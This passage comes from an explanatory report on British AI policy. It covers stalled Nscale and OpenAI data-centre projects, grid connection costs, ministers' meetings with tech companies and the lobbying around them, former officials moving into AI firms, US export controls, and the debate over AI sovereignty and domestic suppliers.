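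Between November 2024 and June 2025 the queue for grid connections grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts, and data centres accounted for at least 80 of them. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed a stricter test. Large data centres would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accepted a connection, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. Developers would get the money back when the site received power and lose it if they left the queue early. For the 67 megawatts of a full Stargate UK, the fee would be between £16 million and £48 million. Nscale would have had good reason to get a firm order from OpenAI before paying it.

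### No power at Loughton

Nscale's project at Loughton was separate from Stargate UK and had a much more firmly committed customer in Microsoft. Nscale said in September 2025 that the two companies had "entered a commitment" there, and Microsoft planned to use the chips for Azure, its cloud service. Nscale also obtained planning permission, but it did not have electricity for the site.

In July 2026, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the site's 90-megawatt connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. Running continuously at that capacity, the site would use as much electricity as about 315,000 typical British homes. The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* reported that Nscale had talked to Bloom Energy, a Californian company whose fuel cells can generate electricity on site from natural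 gas. By late September the delay had grown much longer, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent capacity at Loughton. The newspaper gave no reason and Microsoft did not comment, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). The lack of power is the obvious explanation, especially as the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue". It said it remained committed to Loughton and to Britain, and was looking at other power sources and other British sites.

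Stargate UK and Loughton together accounted for 54,040 of the 58,640 GPUs that Nscale had announced for Britain, or 92%. OpenAI has paused Stargate UK, and Loughton has lost its main customer and may have no grid power for years. Loughton also shows that these plans had a weakness besides OpenAI's vague wording, because even with a committed customer, Nscale could not open a data centre without a grid connection.

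Nscale, NVIDIA and the telecoms company BT are going ahead with a smaller project, and plan up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity at three existing BT sites. That is not far short of the 17 megawatts that Stargate UK's first 8,000 GPUs would have needed. The Next Web calls it a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised, which is true of the full 67 megawatts. Using BT's existing buildings may avoid some of the delays that stopped Loughton.

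Nscale has grown very quickly, mostly by borrowing and by building abroad. Its debt rose from $79 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion on 30 September 2026, and it lost $1.69 billion in nine months on revenue of about $308 million. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports these figures from the prospectus for the company's planned share listing. Nscale told investors it would need more capital. Its largest customer is now Anthropic, with a contract worth up to $44.6 billion. If OpenAI wanted to revive Stargate UK, it would be asking Nscale for money and attention that the company has largely promised to others.

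The government has not changed course. In November 2026 the growth minister said that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). OpenAI has not announced a restart of Stargate UK. The government's most direct answer to OpenAI's complaint about energy is the electricity discount due in April 2027. The discount depends on Parliament passing legislation in time, and ministers can reconsider it in 2030, according to Mondaq.

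## Is the government too close to US AI companies?

The charge that the government is too close to American AI companies combines three claims: that the companies get far more of ministers' time than anyone else, that officials make agreements with them without inviting rivals to compete, and that Britain is coming to depend on technology it does not control. The evidence is strongest for the third. In the week of the signing, Donald Campbell argued in *Keir Starmer's Government is Sleepwalking Britain* that deals with OpenAI and Google would make the country "a rule taker from Silicon Valley". Campbell works for Foxglove, the campaign group that had called ministers too ready to believe sales pitches.

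### Who meets ministers

Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 161 recorded meetings between the government and the technology industry from July to December 2024, Labour's first six months in office, or about six a week. Ministers held 90 of these meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and 24 with two lobby groups, TechUK and the Startup Coalition. Senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office held the other 47 with the same five companies. OpenAI is not one of the five, so the total is evidence of the industry's access in general rather than OpenAI's.

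The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption looked only at AI data centres and the Growth Zones, from July 2024 to June 2026. It sent 40 freedom-of-information requests to 18 public bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Ministers and the two most senior ranks of civil servant had met 137 businesses, some of them several times, as well as two community groups and no environmental groups. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met the two community groups only after deciding to put Growth Zones in those groups' areas.

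The 84% is close to the figure in an earlier study of six departments. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that businesses made up 82.6% of those who met ministers and officials, while civil society and consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2%. The 84% and 82.6% measure slightly different things, but they suggest that AI companies benefit from Whitehall's general habit of meeting mostly businesses rather than from special treatment. The absence of environmental groups is harder to excuse, because data centres need so much electricity and water.

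A government spokesperson told the Guardian that ministers meet these companies to make sure data centres bring jobs and benefits to the places that host them. The spokesperson added that the government welcomes environmental groups' views and that the planning system considers community benefits locally. Spotlight counted only the most senior people, so more junior officials could have consulted environmental groups without appearing in its figures. The government has said that it engaged with such groups, but Smoke (2026), in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres*, found no evidence that it had.

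A count of meetings cannot show who asked for them, what anyone said, or whether they changed a decision. A meeting counts the same whether a minister summoned Meta to complain about online safety or heard its objections to regulation.

The counts also leave out many contacts with lobbyists. According to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), ministers need not report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls with lobbyists, and special advisers (political appointees who work for ministers) need not declare any meetings with them. The Guardian found that Starmer's business adviser had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large US technology companies. According to Spotlight, a special adviser, Jade Leung, led the Growth Zones policy, so many of the most important conversations about it may have left no public record.

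Records of what was said in meetings are better evidence than the number of meetings. Democracy for Sale obtained notes of a September 2024 call in which Amazon's cloud executives asked Kyle and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, about the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The regulator was then examining both Amazon's position in cloud computing and its investment in Anthropic. Kyle said that the CMA was independent, but also offered to "advocate" for Amazon and called himself the champion of the sector. The CMA dropped the Anthropic case before the end of September and continued the cloud investigation. It said that Anthropic's British turnover and the two companies' market share were too small for the merger rules to apply, and the notes do not show that Kyle influenced the decision. Still, he had offered to help a company while a regulator was investigating it, which is more troubling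 than frequent introductory meetings.

DSIT said it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector" and would always act in the public interest. It pointed to £44 billion of AI investment over the previous year. Like the pledges around Stargate UK, that figure is unaudited.

Kyle also met Altman before they signed the memorandum. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that the two had dined together that March and April, and that they had discussed giving everyone in Britain ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, at a possible cost of £2 billion. People close to the talks said Kyle never took the idea very seriously, and the government did not pursue it. Few suppliers can put a £2 billion proposal to a cabinet minister in person, though Altman's access did not guarantee a sale.

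### From government to AI companies

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, the Conservative Chancellor from 2010 to 2016, to lead its OpenAI for Countries programme, which includes Stargate UK. Nick Clegg, Deputy Prime Minister until 2015 and later a senior executive at Meta, joined Nscale's board in March 2026. Former ministers are expected to seek official advice on new jobs only for two years after leaving office, so neither appointment needed vetting.

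Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, less than two years after he left office as prime minister. The committee that then vetted such appointments advised him not to lobby the government for either company, or advise either on government contracts, for two years after he left office. That period ended in July 2026. The committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice.

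Spotlight found that AI companies hired 38 former ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers between July 2024 and September 2026. Nine came from DSIT, including a former minister for AI and a former director of AI opportunities, and some top officials went to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to say whether 38 is a lot without knowing how many senior people left government in those years and where the rest went. A job offer also does not show that an official favoured the company beforehand. But former officials know how departments make decisions and whom to call, and an official who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it.

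### Agreements without a tender

Twelve days before the OpenAI memorandum, the government announced an agreement with Google Cloud that included free training for civil servants. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* that a government source told the Guardian the work was "not put out to public tender, as no money was changing hands". Kirkwood objected to the lack of transparency in both agreements and worried that Kyle's good relations with the companies had given them an advantage.

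The two agreements carry different risks. OpenAI and DSIT agreed to look for opportunities, whereas Google offered something that civil servants would actually use.

Suppose a department's engineers take Google's free course and build a few prototypes on its cloud. A year later, the department invites bids for a permanent system. Google's rivals may offer a lower price, but choosing one of them would mean retraining the engineers and rebuilding the prototypes. Officials could honestly conclude that Google was the best value. Google might also understand the department's needs better, because it would have spent a year answering the engineers' questions.

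The Procurement Act would not normally apply to the free course, because it covers contracts "for pecuniary interest", meaning the supplier receives something of economic value. It would apply to the later purchase if that was large enough. Officials who consult a supplier while preparing a purchase must take steps to stop it gaining an unfair advantage, for example by giving its rivals the same information. If they can't remove the advantage, they must exclude the supplier. They must also manage conflicts of interest, and they generally can't write a specification around one company's brand when equivalent products would do.

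These rules deal fairly well with inside knowledge and rigged specifications. They do less about the cost of switching, which officials may legitimately take into account. It is also unclear whether general talks under a memorandum would count as preparing a purchase when none is planned. And a department may not need a new competition if it can get a model through an existing cloud contract, as the engineers behind Humphrey did.

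There is no public evidence that a free agreement has won OpenAI or Google a later contract. OpenAI lost GOV.UK Chat to Anthropic despite its memorandum, which counts against the idea that signing one secures the work. But Anthropic had also signed a memorandum, so the switch is little evidence of how companies without such agreements fare. MPs reported concerns that a few large companies dominate the AI market and that government procurement "is not set up to get the best from all suppliers", according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The Cabinet Office and DSIT told the MPs that they were dealing with the problem.

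### Four tests of sovereignty

People who argue about sovereign AI often define it differently. Their definitions depend on where the chips are located, who owns them, which country's laws apply to the operator, and who can withdraw the model.

| Test | Stargate UK as announced |
|---|---|
| Where do the chips stand? | In Britain, with Cobalt Park the only named site |
| Who owns them? | Probably Nscale, a private British company |
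| Whose law binds the operator? | British law for Nscale's data centres; American law as well for OpenAI's service |
| Who can withdraw the model? | OpenAI, and potentially the US government |

The plan does well on location and reasonably well on ownership. It is mixed on law, because two companies would have operated different parts of the system. America's CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data they host, even on servers abroad, according to a July 2026 briefing by the House of Lords Library. An American order to OpenAI might therefore still have covered a British bank's files stored near Newcastle. In 2025 a Microsoft executive, under oath before the French Senate, declined to guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

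In March 2026 DSIT minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for government data. He said that British organisations must protect personal data they send abroad, and that an official assessment of one arrangement for transfers to the US had considered US laws on government access to data. His answer did not address sensitive material other than personal data, such as defence plans.

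Stargate UK does worst on the last test. In June 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced similar restrictions. By mid-July all three models were available again, reportedly with some limits. The US government had shown it could interrupt foreign access to a leading model at short notice. A similar order covering OpenAI's models could have interrupted the service at Cobalt Park even if a British company owned every chip there.

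British ownership of the computers would still have had some benefit. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) says Britain has about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity, but only about 0.1% is under its sovereign control. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through remote control systems, and the researchers warn that the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. If OpenAI had withdrawn from Stargate UK, Nscale would have kept the computers and could presumably have run other models on them.

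On 7 July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science Diplomacy: Sovereignty, Strategy, and the Global Race*. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the committee cited the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain might be unable to count on its allies for technologies important to growth and national security. It called for a clearer strategy. In May it had called the government "worryingly comfortable" with relying on a few large technology suppliers, though it was most concerned about the data company Palantir.

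The government's own tools are exposed to the same risk. Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of eleven Cabinet Office AI tools relied on US models. That ratio does not show how important each tool is or how hard it would be to replace its model. Humphrey's engineers could switch suppliers quite easily, which protects them against a price rise by OpenAI but much less against an American export order if all the alternatives are American too.

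Reliance on American cloud companies is older and involves far more money. Public bodies spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers, of which £9.9 billion went to the largest cloud companies or their resellers, according to The Next Web (2026). The CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft held entrenched market power, but chose voluntary commitments over binding rules.

Ed Newton-Rex, whose request revealed the models behind Humphrey, also saw a political danger. He argued that the government could not regulate AI companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings", as quoted in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*. Dependence would make a confrontation with these companies more damaging for the government. The evidence so far shows that the government is exposed to such pressure, but there is no documented case of OpenAI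 threatening to withdraw a service to get its way with the government.

### The case for working with them anyway

No British company sells a general-purpose model that matches the best from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Forbes's 2026 list of the 50 most promising private AI companies has 44 from the United States and one from Britain, Synthesia, which makes video avatars. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $242.6 billion between them, according to the Lords Library. The British government's sovereign AI fund has £500 million, and ministers would be very unlikely to catch up even if they spent all of it on a rival to ChatGPT.

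Refusing American models would therefore mean using weaker ones or going without. Officials would lose tools such as Consult, at least until someone rebuilt them. Businesses would face the same choice if the refusal extended to them, while their foreign competitors kept using the best systems. Britain could also lose influence over safety. The AI Security Institute has found dozens of weaknesses because companies let it test their models, and it would probably find such access harder to get if Britain shut those companies out.

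Some people and organisations outside the industry's largest firms also defend interdependence. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a body for the open-technology industry, argues that no country can build valuable software alone and that governments should open technology up "instead of policing where it’s from". The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices about AI, and argues that most countries will gain more from using it widely than from trying to build the most advanced models. Narayan has made a similar case to Parliament, defining AI sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to secure continued access, leverage that Britain would gain by holding enough chips, buying from several suppliers and eventually building its own technology.

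This is a convincing case against cutting ties with OpenAI, but most critics want better terms. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) accepts that Britain can't be self-sufficient, but faults its partnerships for providing access to technology without building lasting British capacity. It recommends agreements that require companies to share knowledge and develop products jointly with British partners, neither of which the OpenAI memorandum requires. The Oxford researchers propose that Britain secure control of the computing needed for critical national functions, and join countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea to build advanced models together. Britain could pursue both proposals while civil servants use ChatGPT.

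Narayan's strategy of buying from several companies gives Britain leverage over each of them, but less over the US government if most of them are American. Four of the five AI companies that have signed memorandums with the government have their headquarters or parent company in the United States, and the fifth, Cohere, is Canadian.

### British suppliers and a new government

Ministers have put money into reducing this dependence. Besides the £500 million fund, in June 2026 they announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware that combines public and private investment. It includes a £750 million supercomputer, of which £400 million is available for specialised chips that British companies could compete to supply.

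On 2 December 2026 the government announced the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme that makes the state an early customer for British AI companies. The companies keep the intellectual property they create. Arondite, a defence technology company, received £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword received £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure over 18 months, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot simply switch it off.

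Both contracts address the right problem. Arondite's should make it cheaper to leave a supplier, and Doubleword's could give officials a fallback that would do well on all four tests. But together they are worth £5.1 million, less than 3% of the scheme, and neither will produce a British alternative to OpenAI's best models.

The ministers who made the original agreements have left office. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and sacked Kyle, who had moved from DSIT to become Business Secretary. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as Technology Secretary, also left the government (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Narayan stayed and was promoted to Minister for Artificial Intelligence, working jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. He is the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan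 becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government has also set up an AI Taskforce at its centre, with a prime ministerial adviser, to drive its overall strategy.

Policy has changed much less than the people and departments. The fund for British companies and the hardware plan both date from Starmer's time, and Burnham's ministers have continued to support data centres. They have also brought OpenAI and Anthropic into the new biosecurity laboratory. In October Spotlight called for a pause on new Growth Zones and data centres until there are strict criteria for developing them. It also called on the government to publish its meetings with AI companies every month, including those held by special advisers. Publishing the meetings would take very little effort and would make it much easier to tell whether the new government listens to a wider range of people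 than the last one did.
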